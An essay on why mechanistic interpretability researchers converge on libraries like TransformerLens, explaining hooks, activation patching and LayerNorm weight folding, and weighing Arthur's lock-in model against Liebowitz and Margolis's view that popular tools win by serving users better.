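# Why researchers converge on the same interpretability software: lock-in or shared judgement

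## Interpretability libraries and what their users might agree on

Interpretability libraries are software packages for recording and changing the internal values of a neural network while it runs. Researchers use them for experiments in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which algorithms a network has learned. A few have become standard, above all TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda released in 2022. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026), a review of the field, calls TransformerLens a key practical tool for such experiments.

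Many researchers may use the same package because they have judged its methods sound. They may also have chosen it because it came early, the tutorials used it, or their colleagues already had code for it. To tell these explanations apart, one needs to know roughly what the software does, since its users could be agreeing about quite different things.

### What a library does

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for coming next. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The model computes the scores through many layers, and the intermediate values are called activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the layers share a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector, uses it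 to compute an update and adds the update back. GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model that interpretability researchers have studied heavily, has 12 layers and a residual stream vector with 768 entries.

Ordinary software for running such models gives easy access to the weights, the fixed numbers that training produced. Activations are much harder to access, according to the opening comment of the library's main source file (TransformerLens, *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py*, 2026). The library therefore provides hooks, named points in the network where the user can attach a function. When the model reaches a hook, the function receives the current activation and can store it for later or return a different value for the model to continue with.

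One simple use of these libraries is to switch off part of a model. In TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, Nanda sets the values of one attention head in the first layer to zero. An attention head is a part of a layer that moves information between token positions. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the text, rises from 3.999 to 5.453.

Activation patching is more informative, because it replaces an activation with one from a different input. In the clean prompt of Nanda's example, John and Mary go to a store and Mary gives a bottle of milk to someone, so the next word should be "John". In the corrupted prompt, John gives the milk, so the next word should be "Mary". The measure is the model's score for "John" as the next word minus its score for "Mary". GPT-2 Small gets 4.276 on the clean prompt and −2.738 on the corrupted one. Since softmax exponentiates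 the scores, "John" is about 72 times as probable as "Mary" on the clean prompt, and "Mary" is about 15 times as probable as "John" on the corrupted one.

The user first runs the clean prompt and stores all the activations. Then the user runs the corrupted prompt, but at one chosen hook overwrites the activation with its stored clean counterpart, lets the model finish, and reads off the new difference. A simple formula puts the result on a scale where 0 means that the patch did nothing and 1 that it restored the clean behaviour in full:

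recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (patched + 2.738) / 7.014

If a patch raised the difference to 2.873 (an invented figure), the recovery would be 5.611 / 7.014, or 0.80. Nanda repeats the procedure on the residual stream at every layer and position. In the early layers, only the position of the changed name matters, because the prompts differ nowhere else. Heads in layers 7 and 8 then move the information to the final position, where the model uses it to predict a name.

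Direct logit attribution needs only one run. The final state of the residual stream is the sum of everything the model's components wrote into it, so a word's score is very nearly a sum too. The user multiplies each component's contribution by the output matrix, the weights that turn the final state into scores, and reads off how much each head or layer adds to the score of "John". The score is not exactly a sum because a normalisation layer sits between the final state and the output matrix. This layer causes considerable problems, which are discussed below.

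### The main libraries

*Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) sorts existing packages by function and groups TransformerLens with nnsight (Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, 2024). Both give access to a model's activations. Poché and colleagues built their own package on nnsight, which they use to split models from Hugging Face, the main public source of open models. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues at Stanford University published a third package for the same job, pyvene, in 2024. It lets users write an intervention as a configuration that they can save and share.

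SAELens, by Joseph Bloom and David Chanin (2024), trains and analyses sparse autoencoders. These auxiliary networks break an activation up into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that a person can say what each feature stands for. TransformerLens also had some code for these networks, but its maintainer, Bryce Meyer, removed it from the second major version and sent users to SAELens (Meyer, *TransformerLens 2.0*).

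A researcher can therefore use SAELens and TransformerLens together, so we can't infer from their popularity which one people prefer. If any choice reveals a preference, it is the one among TransformerLens, nnsight and pyvene.

### How TransformerLens began

Nanda used to work on the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, which had an internal tool called Garcon for examining its models. He left to do independent research and, as he writes on the front page of TransformerLens, became extremely frustrated with the public software, which included excellent packages for training and running models but very little for looking inside them. He wrote TransformerLens to fill that gap, taking its core features from Garcon, and he credits Garcon's builders, Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah. Ecosyste.ms, an index of code repositories, dates the project's repository to 26 August 2022. An early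 version was called EasyTransformer.

Nanda says in the notebook that his main design principle is to keep the time between thinking of an experiment and seeing its result as short as possible. He also wanted people outside the industry laboratories to be able to enter the field with a small model and a free online notebook. On Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, early in 2023, he described the library as "designed to make research fun and not a massive headache". He also recommended his other resources for newcomers, including a beginner's guide, a list of 200 open problems and a long explainer of the field's concepts.

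All of this is about speed and access. Nanda may well have cared just as much about whether the methods were right, but that was not the problem he set out to solve. A library that provides both speed and access can gain users who have never asked whether the methods are right.

### What adoption figures count

The project's front page shows a running total of downloads, and the maintainers ask users to cite the library in their papers. However, neither the download total nor the number of citations is a count of researchers.

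Downloads are the worse of the two. PyPI, the index most people use to install Python packages, does not display download counts, and the Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* explains why. Pip, the usual installer, keeps a local copy of what it has downloaded, which hides repeated installations. Mirrors of the index can push the count up or down, and some people run scripts to inflate it. In the guide's example, pytest, a popular testing tool, had 26,190,085 downloads in 30 days, of which 24,334,215 came through pip. The other 7% or so came from mirrors and other programs. Even the pip figure doesn't measure the number of people using a package, since a test server that reinstalls it every night also uses pip. The guide adds that a large number of downloads does not make a project good.

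Citations at least come from people who wrote a paper, but an author may cite a library out of courtesy, to compare it with another, or to criticise it. Stars on GitHub, the site that hosts the code, are bookmarks, and hardly anybody removes one after switching to a different tool. The figure of more than 9,000 models on the front page is the number the library can load, not the number that users have loaded.

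The front page's list of research that used TransformerLens is perhaps more telling, because Nanda is an author of five of its eight entries. The list is only a selection and leaves out a great deal of later work, but it suggests that much of the library's early use involved Nanda, who wrote it.

### Weight processing

By default, the older TransformerLens interface rewrites a model's weights when it loads the model, which makes the internals easier to analyse without changing the predictions. *Further Comments*, a technical note that accompanies the code, gives the derivation, and TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* describes the separate steps. The redesigned version 3.0, which TransformerLens (2026) announced in April, keeps the original weights by default.

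Most of the work concerns LayerNorm, the normalisation layer through which every component reads the residual stream. It does four things to a vector x₀:

1. It subtracts the mean of the entries: x₁ = x₀ − mean(x₀).
2. It divides by their typical size: x₂ = x₁ / √mean(x₁²).
3. It multiplies each entry by a learned scale w: x₃ = x₂ · w.
4. It adds a learned bias b: x₄ = x₃ + b.

After this comes a linear step with weights W and bias B, which computes x₄W + B. Only the division resists simplification. The scale and the bias can move into the next weights, because

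x₄W + B = x₂ (diag(w) W) + (bW + B),

where diag(w) is the matrix with w on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The library stores diag(w)W as the new weights and bW + B as the new bias, and LayerNorm keeps only its first two operations. This is folding.

The second step centres the weights that write to the residual stream. If a model subtracts the mean whenever a component reads from the stream, the mean of what a component writes has no effect on the model's predictions, so the library removes it in advance. Many newer models use a normalisation variant called RMSNorm that skips the subtraction, and centring would change their predictions.

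The third step centres the output matrix. For each entry of the residual stream, the library subtracts the average of that entry's weights over the vocabulary. Every word's score then falls by the same amount c, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged because the factor e^(−c) cancels between the numerator and the denominator.

A toy model with two entries in its residual stream and two words in its vocabulary, "John" and "Mary", illustrates all three steps. Component A writes (4, 0) and component B writes (1, 1), so the final state is (5, 1). LayerNorm subtracts the mean of 3 to get (2, −2), then divides by the typical size of 2 to get (1, −1). Multiplying by a scale of (2, 1) and adding a bias of (0, 1) gives (2, 0). The output matrix has rows (3, 1) and (−1, 1), with John in the first column. The scores are therefore 2·(3, 1) + 0·(−1, 1) = (6, 2), and John's probability is e⁶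 / (e⁶ + e²) = 0.982.

Folding changes the rows of the output matrix to (6, 2) and (−1, 1) and turns the LayerNorm bias into an output bias of (−1, 1). Centring the writing weights makes A write (2, −2) and B write (0, 0). Centring the output matrix changes its first row to (2, −2) but leaves the second row and the output bias unchanged, because they already average zero. The scores are now 1·(2, −2) − 1·(−1, 1) + (−1, 1) = (2, −2), so John still leads by 4.

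| Quantity | Original weights | Processed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Component A writes | (4, 0) | (2, −2) |
| Component B writes | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Final state of the residual stream | (5, 1) | (2, −2) |
| Vector that reaches the output matrix | (2, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Scores for John and Mary | (6, 2) | (2, −2) |
| Probability of John | 0.982 | 0.982 |

Raw and processed weights therefore give the same predictions, but almost all the intermediate values differ. This matters a lot for direct logit attribution. If a user multiplies B's original contribution by the original output matrix, the result is (3, 1) + (−1, 1) = (2, 2), so B seems to add 2 points to the score of "John". But it would add the same 2 points to "Mary", and LayerNorm removes B's contribution before it reaches the output matrix anyway. With processed weights, B gets zero, which is the better answer. The guide to the new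 interface, TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, tells users to switch processing on for this kind of analysis and describes the attributions from raw weights as wrong.

In GPT-2 Small, folding produces an output bias that favours common words over rare ones in every sentence. Nanda's notebook gives this bias as 2.8995 for "John" and 1.6034 for "Mary". The 1.30-point difference makes John 3.66 times as probable as Mary before the sentence has any influence, and it is nearly a third of the 4.276 points in the patching example. It doesn't change the patching score, because it enters all three terms of the formula and cancels. However, the library also moves a constant out of each attention head and into a bias that belongs to the whole layer, so setting a head to zero removes less in the processed model than in the original.

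### Names, accuracy and validity

One possibility is that users of such a library are agreeing on a convention, a choice among equally good options that is useful because others make it too. TransformerLens gives the name "blocks.0.hook_resid_pre" to the residual stream as it enters the first layer. Any other name would have worked, but a shared one lets people read each other's code and run the same analysis on another model by changing a single word, as Nanda does in the notebook when he moves from GPT-2 to a smaller relative. Researchers can use the same hook names without agreeing on what matters in a neural network.

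Users may also agree on implementation accuracy, meaning whether the software computes what it is supposed to. Under the old design, as the migration guide from TransformerLens explains, developers had to map every model architecture into one common implementation. A mistake in that work would have given users the activations of a slightly different model. The developers run tests that compare the library's output with Hugging Face's, but problems still occur. A commenter on *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour*, a post about a version of GPT-2 that works without the normalisation layer, shared code for loading that model into TransformerLens. The code has to set one constant by hand because the library overwrites it on loading. Nanda's notebook has a smaller error of a similar kind, where the text describes removing head 7 but the code removes head 8. None of these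 problems is serious, and users who find them can report them, but they show that accuracy has to be checked.

Method validity is harder to establish. A method is valid if the quantity it computes supports the conclusion a researcher draws from it, and an error-free library doesn't guarantee that. For example, direct logit attribution and the direct effect are both meant to measure what a component contributes to the output, but they handle LayerNorm differently. Direct logit attribution divides the component's contribution by the scale LayerNorm computed in the original run. The direct effect is the change in the score when the contribution is removed and LayerNorm recomputes the scale.

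Direct logit attribution and the direct effect measured by deleting a component can disagree badly. If we add a component C that writes (1, −1) to the toy model, the centred state grows from (2, −2) to (3, −3), and direct logit attribution credits C with a third of it, which is worth 2 points of John's lead. If we then delete C, the state shrinks back to (2, −2), but LayerNorm again turns it into (1, −1). The scores do not change, so the direct effect of C is zero. The toy model exaggerates the problem, because in two dimensions LayerNorm's division can produce only (1, −1) and (−1, 1). But the disagreement also occurs in real models. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* compares the two measures for each head of GPT-2 Small and finds a discrepancy, which disappears in a version of the model without LayerNorm. To the researchers' surprise, removing LayerNorm did not make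 attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching, any more accurate.

Deciding which of the two measures a researcher should report for an ordinary model requires an argument about what "contributes" should mean, which testing against Hugging Face cannot provide.

A user who loads GPT-2 through the older interface takes on all of this with a single line of code: the hook names, a reliance on the folding code being correct, and a model in the form that the developers think is right for attribution. The line is the same whether the user spent a month comparing the alternatives or copied it from a tutorial. Thousands of researchers who write it may therefore agree on the validity of the methods, the accuracy of the code, a set of names, or nothing at all.

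## The case that convergence is lock-in

Each researcher who adopts a library gives the next one another reason to adopt it, because one more person can answer questions about it and there is one more project to build on. If this effect is strong enough, a library can become standard because the first researchers happened to choose it. Economists call it lock-in when newcomers keep choosing the leading option because it leads, regardless of what they would otherwise have preferred.

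The best-known model of lock-in is by the economist W. Brian Arthur, who presented it in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, and published the journal version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, in 1989. Scott Page writes in his introduction to the article, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, that Arthur qualified the prevailing view that markets choose the best technology by showing that it holds only under certain conditions.

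### Arthur's model

Arthur introduces lock-in with an island where cars all arrive at about the same time and drivers may use either side of the road. At first, some drive on the left and some on the right. Once one side happens to get far enough ahead, everyone else joins it. A dog running into the road might have given that side its lead, so its winning doesn't show that it was better.

In Arthur's model, people choose between two new technologies, such as two imaginary interpretability libraries, A and B. They arrive one at a time, and each picks a library and stays with it. Half would prefer A if nobody used either library yet, and half would prefer B. Everyone knows exactly what each library currently offers. An outside observer knows all of this too, except the order in which people arrive. Arthur calls unknown details like this "small events".

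A person's payoff from a library has two parts, a private value and a gain for every earlier user:

payoff from A = private value of A + g · n_A

payoff from B = private value of B + g · n_B

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of people who have already chosen each library, and g is the gain per earlier user. (Arthur allows g to differ between the two kinds of people, but one value is enough here.) Suppose someone's private value is higher for B than for A by an amount v. That person will still choose A if g · n_A is greater than v + g · n_B, which rearranges to

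n_A − n_B > v / g.

So A wins over the people who prefer B once its lead exceeds their private preference divided by the gain per user. If people value their preferred library at 10 and the other at 6, then v is 4. If each earlier user adds 0.5, the critical lead is 4 / 0.5 = 8. For a person who prefers B, the payoffs look like this:

| Users of A | Users of B | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Choice |
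|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 12 | 16 | B |
| 20 | 12 | 16 | 16 | Either |
| 21 | 12 | 16.5 | 16 | A |
| 121 | 12 | 66.5 | 16 | A |

When A leads by 8, a person who prefers B is indifferent between the two, and we can assume that indifferent people stick with their own preference. When A leads by 9, that person chooses A. People who prefer A would choose it anyway, so from then on everybody chooses A and the lead can only grow. In the same way, a lead of 9 for B locks the field into B.

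### How often the less preferred library wins

Until one library leads by 9, everyone chooses the library they prefer. A's lead therefore rises by 1 when someone who prefers A arrives and falls by 1 when someone who prefers B arrives. This is a random walk that ends when the lead reaches 9 or −9.

Let p be the probability that the next person prefers A, and q = 1 − p the probability that they prefer B. An online appendix, *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, gives the formula for unequal shares. If both libraries start from zero and need a lead of L, it becomes

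P(A wins) = (1 − (q/p)^L) / (1 − (q/p)^(2L)) = 1 / (1 + (q/p)^L).

To derive it, write h(d) for the probability that A wins when its lead is d. The next arrival moves the lead up or down by one, so h(d) = p · h(d+1) + q · h(d−1). Since p and q add up to 1, this rearranges to

h(d+1) − h(d) = (q/p) · (h(d) − h(d−1)).

Each rise in h is therefore q/p times the rise before it. There are 2L rises between h(−L) = 0 and h(L) = 1, and the first L add up to h(0), the value at a lead of zero. Dividing the sum of the first L rises by the sum of all 2L gives the formula.

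When arrivals are evenly split, all the rises are equal and each library wins half the time. If 55% of people prefer A, then q/p = 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.818. Raised to the ninth power, this is 0.164, so A wins with probability 1 / 1.164, or 0.859. Everyone still ends up using B about 14% of the time, even though most people prefer A.

This figure depends heavily on how much each earlier user matters:

| Gain per earlier user | Lead that locks the field in | Chance that B wins if 45% prefer it | Average arrivals before lock-in |
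|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 35% | 9 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 14% | 65 |
| 0.1 | 41 | 0.03% | 410 |

The last column is the average final lead divided by the average change per arrival, which is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1. In the middle row, for example, it is 9 · (0.859 − 0.141) / 0.1, or about 65.

A few early adopters decide which library wins, and chance plays a large part, if researchers care a great deal about using what others use. When they care only a little, the majority's favourite almost always wins, so lock-in is compatible with the popular library being the one most people wanted.

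A head start makes a much bigger difference than a small majority. Suppose that 55% of people prefer A and the critical lead is 9, but B already has five users when A appears. B's chance of winning rises to 43%, from 14% with no head start. If B has nine users by then, it has already won. TransformerLens appeared well over a year before the papers presenting nnsight and pyvene, so a head start may well have had a similar effect in interpretability. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, calls the general problem "excess early power", meaning that early adopters' preferences count for more than later ones'.

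According to Klemperer, a firm whose product will be more efficient later can sometimes overcome its early disadvantage by selling cheaply at first. Developers of a rival to TransformerLens can hardly do this, because TransformerLens is already free, so they have to offer something else.

### Arthur's four properties

Arthur describes four properties of markets with increasing returns, where a product becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. He contrasts these markets with ones where the opposite happens, such as hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as suitable dam sites run out.

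Lock-in can be inefficient. The loss in the example above is modest, since neither library is better for everyone. If B wins although 55% of people prefer A, the average newcomer loses 0.55 · 4 − 0.45 · 4 = 0.4 units compared with a world in which everybody uses A. Arthur's 1989 article also contains a starker case, which Douglas Puffert of the University of Warwick sets out in a table. Everyone has the same preferences. Technique A yields 10 to its first user and 0.1 more for each previous adoption, while technique B starts at 4 and gains 0.3 each time. After 30 adoptions either technique would yield 13, and after 90 B would yield 31 and A only 19. But the first person chooses A because 10 is more than 4, the second compares 10.1 with 4, and so on. Nobody ever chooses B, although everyone acts sensibly on the payoffs they face. This result requires no chance events, only that nobody organises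 a move to B.

Inflexibility means that small incentives stop working after lock-in. When A has 20 users and B has 12, someone who would otherwise prefer B is indifferent between the two, so slightly better documentation for B could lead them to choose it. When A has 121 users and B still has 12, B would have to improve by more than 50.5 units to attract even the people who like it best. Each new user of A increases the improvement B needs by half a unit.

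The outcome is also unpredictable. An observer who knows everyone's preferences and payoffs can predict that one library will take over, but not which one. Even in the case with a 55% majority, the best forecast is wrong 14% of the time.

Finally, the process is non-ergodic, which means that small events don't average out over time. Because each earlier user adds 0.5 units, a different order of arrivals can produce a different winner. Economists often call this path dependence. If each earlier user instead took away 0.5 units, perhaps because the maintainers could no longer keep up with requests, even people who prefer A would choose B once A led by more than 8 users. The two libraries would then end up with nearly equal shares of users, whatever the order of arrivals.

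### Network effects, switching costs and learning by using

The model uses a single number for the benefit of earlier users, but that benefit can arise in several ways. Katz and Shapiro's *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985) analyses network effects, which arise when a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. A telephone is directly more useful if more people have one. The effect is indirect for computers, because a popular model attracts more software. A popular car is easier to get repaired, and drivers were slow to buy foreign makes partly because few garages had experience with them.

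An interpretability library becomes more useful as more researchers use it. Two researchers who use the same library can run each other's code. A popular library also attracts more tutorials and ready-made tools, and a user who gets stuck is more likely to find somebody who has had the same problem.

The size of these benefits depends on compatibility. Katz and Shapiro point out that the number of people who own one brand of stereo record player doesn't affect the supply of records, because every record works on every brand. Quadraphonic records were different, because a disc made for one technology would not play on another. The language models on Hugging Face are rather like stereo records, because several libraries can load them, so a new model can benefit the users of all those libraries. Code that refers to TransformerLens's hook names is more like a quadraphonic disc, unless somebody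 writes a converter.

Expectations also matter. In Katz and Shapiro's model, consumers choose based on how large they expect each network to become, so a product can dominate because people expect it to. A doctoral student with several years of research ahead may sensibly choose the library she expects her future collaborators to use, even if she slightly prefers another.

Switching costs arise, as Klemperer explains, when a user has made an investment specific to one supplier and would have to repeat it for another. One of his examples is the effort of learning a new software package. In *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer (2007) explain that switching costs give a seller power over the same buyer, whereas network effects give it power over other buyers.

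People new to interpretability libraries have no such investment to lose. The effort of switching can therefore explain why experienced TransformerLens users stay with it, but can't by itself explain why newcomers join. However, users who stay can give newcomers a reason to join. A supervisor with three years of TransformerLens code has a strong reason not to switch, and her new student then has a reason to learn the same library, because it makes her code usable and her advice easier to follow.

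Arthur also describes "learning by using", a term he takes from Nathan Rosenberg. As people use a technology, they gain experience that leads to better versions of it. Supersonic aircraft improved quickly once they had spent time in the air. Similarly, people who report bugs in a library or add support for new models make the software better for later users.

Learning by using makes lock-in hard to recognise, because the leading product may be the best one available. Arthur suggests that this happened with cars in North America, where petrol engines gained a small lead over steam between 1896 and 1898, manufacturers such as Ransom Olds switched to petrol, and the extra production increased its advantage. He argues that steam might have been preferable with equal development, although he advises caution about such engineering claims. Similarly, a comparison of today's interpretability libraries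 might find that TransformerLens is the best, but it wouldn't show that TransformerLens would still be the best if a rival had been used as much.

### Guides, notebooks and trained tools

Much of the advice for people entering mechanistic interpretability came from Nanda, who wrote TransformerLens. In his 2022 beginner's guide, he made learning the library an explicit goal. He sent readers to Callum McDougall's tutorials for it, suggested loading GPT-2 Small with it, and advised them to borrow from Nanda's own demonstration notebooks so they would have less code to write. In 2023 he wrote a shorter version for participants in a weekend hackathon, again recommending TransformerLens and the same notebooks. The advice was sensible, because participants had only a weekend to find something interesting in a neural network and no reason to spend much of it comparing software.

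Puffert describes a similar process in the history of the typewriter, following an account by the economist Paul David that others dispute. Typing schools and manuals taught touch typing first on the QWERTY keyboard. Offices then bought QWERTY machines because trained typists were available, which gave the next group of typists a reason to learn QWERTY. In interpretability, people who had taken a TransformerLens tutorial went on to write papers and supervise others, and newcomers could build on their code. Unlike the typing instructors in David's account, who were third parties, Nanda was promoting his own library, though McDougall's tutorials fit the typewriter pattern.

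The 2022 guide included advice to consider why a technique should give useful information and where it might fail. Someone who followed all of the guide's advice would have learned some scepticism along with the library, so using a tutorial doesn't show that a person never thought about validity.

By September 2025 Nanda was describing the aim more generally, as learning to run experiments with an interpretability library. He also expected beginners to understand core techniques such as activation patching well enough to code them on a small model. Someone who can do that depends less on any particular package. But the change came three years after TransformerLens appeared, and in Arthur's model neutral advice has little effect once one library is far enough ahead.

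The new guide also gives a rough idea of how long switching would take. Nanda allowed at most a month for learning all the basics, including how transformers work, the main techniques, the literature and the software. Someone who already knows the rest could presumably learn a second library in days. Moving a large codebase would take longer, so switching is probably harder for established research groups than for individual newcomers.

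Researchers who copy a notebook also copy its library's defaults, such as weight processing in older TransformerLens notebooks. If an experiment works, they reuse its loading code in the next project.

Trained sparse autoencoders are perhaps the clearest example of an indirect network effect. They take time and computing power to train, so researchers like to reuse them. To load one for GPT-2 Small in SAELens, a user can enter "blocks.8.hook_resid_pre", TransformerLens's name for the residual stream as it enters the ninth layer. A user of another library first has to find the corresponding point in the model.

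The name is a convention and is easy to translate. The activations may also differ, which is harder to notice. An autoencoder trained on a model with centred weights needs centred activations as input. In the toy model from the previous section, the final state of the residual stream was (5, 1) with the original weights and (2, −2) with the processed ones. An autoencoder trained on the processed model's activations would get the wrong input from a library that supplies the original model's. Subtracting the mean, which is 3 here, fixes this in one line of code. The hard part is knowing that the line is necessary, which users of the more common library may never have to learn.

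These autoencoders will also tie researchers less strongly to TransformerLens if interest in them falls. In his 2025 guide, Nanda called incremental research on sparse autoencoders a fad nearing its end, though he still recommended them as tools for some purposes.

Help from other users plays the role that car repairs play in Katz and Shapiro's paper. The commenter who shared code for loading the GPT-2 without LayerNorm into TransformerLens gave this kind of help. A user of a rarer package might have had to work it out alone. Only someone who knows a library well can help in this way, and a library with more users is more likely to have such a person when a new model comes out.

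### Coding assistants

More recently, AI coding assistants have become another possible cause of lock-in. Some can read instruction files for particular kinds of task. Users can install one such file, Orchestra Research's *transformer-lens-interpretability*, with a single command. It describes TransformerLens as "the de facto standard library" for mechanistic interpretability on GPT-style models, and directs the assistant to use the file's instructions for tasks such as activation patching.

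Someone can ask a coding assistant for a patching experiment without naming any software and receive working TransformerLens code. The assistant has then chosen the library, which the user would otherwise have done. TransformerLens gains a user who may not know that nnsight exists.

However, Orchestra Research's file also recommends nnsight or pyvene for models that are not transformers, nnsight for running very large models on remote computers, and SAELens for training sparse autoencoders. An assistant that follows these instructions will sometimes steer a user away from TransformerLens because of what the task requires.

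Such files can also spread mistakes. The example code loads models through the older interface, which by default folds LayerNorm's learned scale into the next weights. One snippet, presented as the correct way to account for LayerNorm, then tries to read that scale from the layer where it used to be. Another example, which performs direct logit attribution, leaves out LayerNorm's division. Within a single prompt, the division scales every head's contribution by the same factor, so the heads are still ranked correctly, but their contributions have the wrong size. Someone who copies a tutorial might notice such problems while working through it, but someone who only looks at the final plot is less likely to.

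Coding assistants may favour established libraries even without instructions to do so, because they learn from existing code and a library used in more notebooks gives them more examples. That would be a network effect too, since every public notebook would improve the help available to the next user. But a good assistant can also make it easier to leave a library, by translating notebooks into another one and explaining unfamiliar code. In 2025 Nanda advised giving a language model the source code of whatever library one is using, which should help most with the libraries least common in its training data.

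In Arthur's model, an assistant that works best with the leading library increases g, the gain from each earlier user. An assistant that answers questions equally well about every library reduces g, because other users' help matters less. The effect could be large in either direction. In the table above, reducing g from 0.5 to 0.1 raised the critical lead from 9 to 41 and cut the less preferred library's chance from 14% to almost nothing. We can't infer which effect is stronger from the existence of an instruction file. Testing this would require giving assistants the same interpretability task with and without such a file and seeing which library they choose.

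### What the model leaves open

Arthur ended his working paper by saying it remained to be shown whether the properties he derived apply to any part of the real economy. For interpretability libraries, the strength of people's private preferences and the gain from each earlier user matter most. The values of 4 and 0.5 are made up, and other values give very different results.

The gain from each additional user is also unlikely to stay constant. In the example, a library with 1,009 users locks out one with 1,000 because only the difference counts. That seems wrong for software, where the tenth person who can answer questions helps a lot but the thousandth adds very little. Arthur recognised this, and noted that if the gains level off, the two technologies can share the market. Lock-in requires the gains from other people's adoption to exceed the differences in people's preferences. If those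 gains can never exceed 3 units, someone who prefers B by 4 units will choose B however many people use A.

Researchers appear to want different things. Poché and colleagues built Interpreto on nnsight in 2025, when TransformerLens had been available for three years. Nobody would have made that choice under complete lock-in. Arthur gives an older example from the cotton industry, where two kinds of spinning machine shared the market until the 1920s. The more efficient kind needed a narrow range of cotton grades and the other could handle a wider range, so manufacturers chose according to the cotton they could get. Interpretability may have divided similarly, with TransformerLens most common for small transformers and nnsight more attractive for very large or unusual models. Lock-in could still exist within one of these groups.

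The people in Arthur's model also choose once and never change their minds, while a researcher can install two libraries and use both in one project. This weakens the lock-in mechanism for individuals, but that option matters less for a group whose members all need to work on the same code.

The model also doesn't specify where private preferences come from. Somebody may prefer library A by 4 units because they have checked that its attribution method is valid, or because they like the colours of its plots. Up to a lead of 8, each person's choice reveals which library they prefer, though not why. After that everyone chooses the leader, including people who have examined its methods and judged them inadequate. In the example with a 55% majority, this happens after about 65 arrivals on average, and an observer would learn nothing about the preferences of the next thousand users from their choices.

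## The case that popular libraries win by serving users better

Arthur's model shows that a library most people would not have chosen can become standard, but not that this happens often. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis argue in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) that it rarely does. In their view, a popular product usually has many users because it suits them, and when a clearly better one appears, someone has a reason to help people switch. On this account, TransformerLens became standard because it met researchers' needs better than any available alternative.

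### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis complain that people use "path dependence" for three different claims. In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. Someone who happens to part their hair on the left may do so for life and be no worse off. In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time. In third-degree path dependence, somebody knew enough to see that another option was better, and there was a feasible way to get it, but people ended up with the worse one anyway.

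Liebowitz and Margolis count only this last kind as a failure, because in the other two nobody could have done better with the knowledge they had. They also treat the cost of organizing a switch like any other cost. Suppose every user would gain from moving together to another product, but finding out everyone's plans and persuading them would cost more than the gain. Liebowitz and Margolis would then regard staying put as efficient.

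If two libraries differed only in their hook names, researchers would settle on whichever came first, and nobody would be worse off. This would be a case of first-degree path dependence.

TransformerLens's original design looks more like second-degree path dependence, where a choice that was reasonable at the time later proves inferior. Rebuilding each model in one common implementation worked well for the small GPT-style models that many people were studying in 2022, but it became a burden as the number of model architectures grew.

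A third-degree error would occur if, for example, by 2024 most researchers knew they would be better off with nnsight, even after rewriting their code, but each stayed with TransformerLens only because the others did. It could also occur if most preferred nnsight but each wrongly believed that the others didn't.

These degrees measure only what users lose. In the first-degree case they lose nothing, but they would have been just as happy with the other library, so we can't infer from the winner's popularity what they think of its methods. Adoption could therefore be poor evidence of shared judgement even if Liebowitz and Margolis are right that avoidable errors are rare.

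### Overtaking an early leader

In Arthur's starkest example, everyone chooses technique A because its payoff starts at 10 and B's at 4, although B's payoff rises by 0.3 with each adoption and would eventually be much higher. Liebowitz and Margolis object that choosing A is an avoidable error only if somebody knows B's later payoffs, and that anyone who knows them can profit from that knowledge.

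Suppose a company owns B, and nobody has adopted either technique yet. The first adopter would get 10 from A and only 4 from B, so the company must pay them 6 to choose B. The second would get 4.3 from B, so 5.7 is enough. After 20 adoptions, B yields 10 by itself and the payments can stop. They will have cost

6 + 5.7 + 5.4 + … + 0.3 = 63.

The company can then start charging. B yields 33.7 by the hundredth adopter, while the first user of A would still get only 10. The company could collect up to 948 from those last 80 adopters, so the original 63 is an excellent investment. In Arthur's version nobody owns either technique, so nobody makes that investment.

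Liebowitz and Margolis also consider a version in which everyone's payoff depends on how many people eventually use the technique. They point out that if people know there will be more than 30 adopters, everyone choosing B is a stable outcome, since nobody would gain by choosing A alone. But everyone choosing A is also stable, because one person who switched to B would get only 4. People need to know that B is better and have a reason to expect others to choose it.

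Their main real example is home video recorders, where a two-year head start did not protect a product that lacked a feature people wanted. Sony began selling Betamax in April 1975, with tapes that held one hour. VHS machines reached American shops in the summer of 1977 and could record for four hours, long enough for a football game. By the middle of 1979 VHS was outselling Betamax by more than two to one in the United States, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it.

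Puffert agrees that Betamax was not the better product for home users, but he does not think this rules out path dependence. He cites Cusumano and colleagues, who found that suppliers and distributors increasingly backed VHS because they saw others doing so. Longer tapes may have given VHS its lead, and the lead then attracted more support.

In *The Quest for QWERTY* (2009), Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan studied the same problem in the laboratory. Small groups chose repeatedly between two platforms whose value depended on who else joined, and in some games the inferior platform had a head start. The groups moved to the better platform anyway. This supports Liebowitz and Margolis, although a handful of people who choose again every few minutes can correct a bad start much more easily than a research field with years of code.

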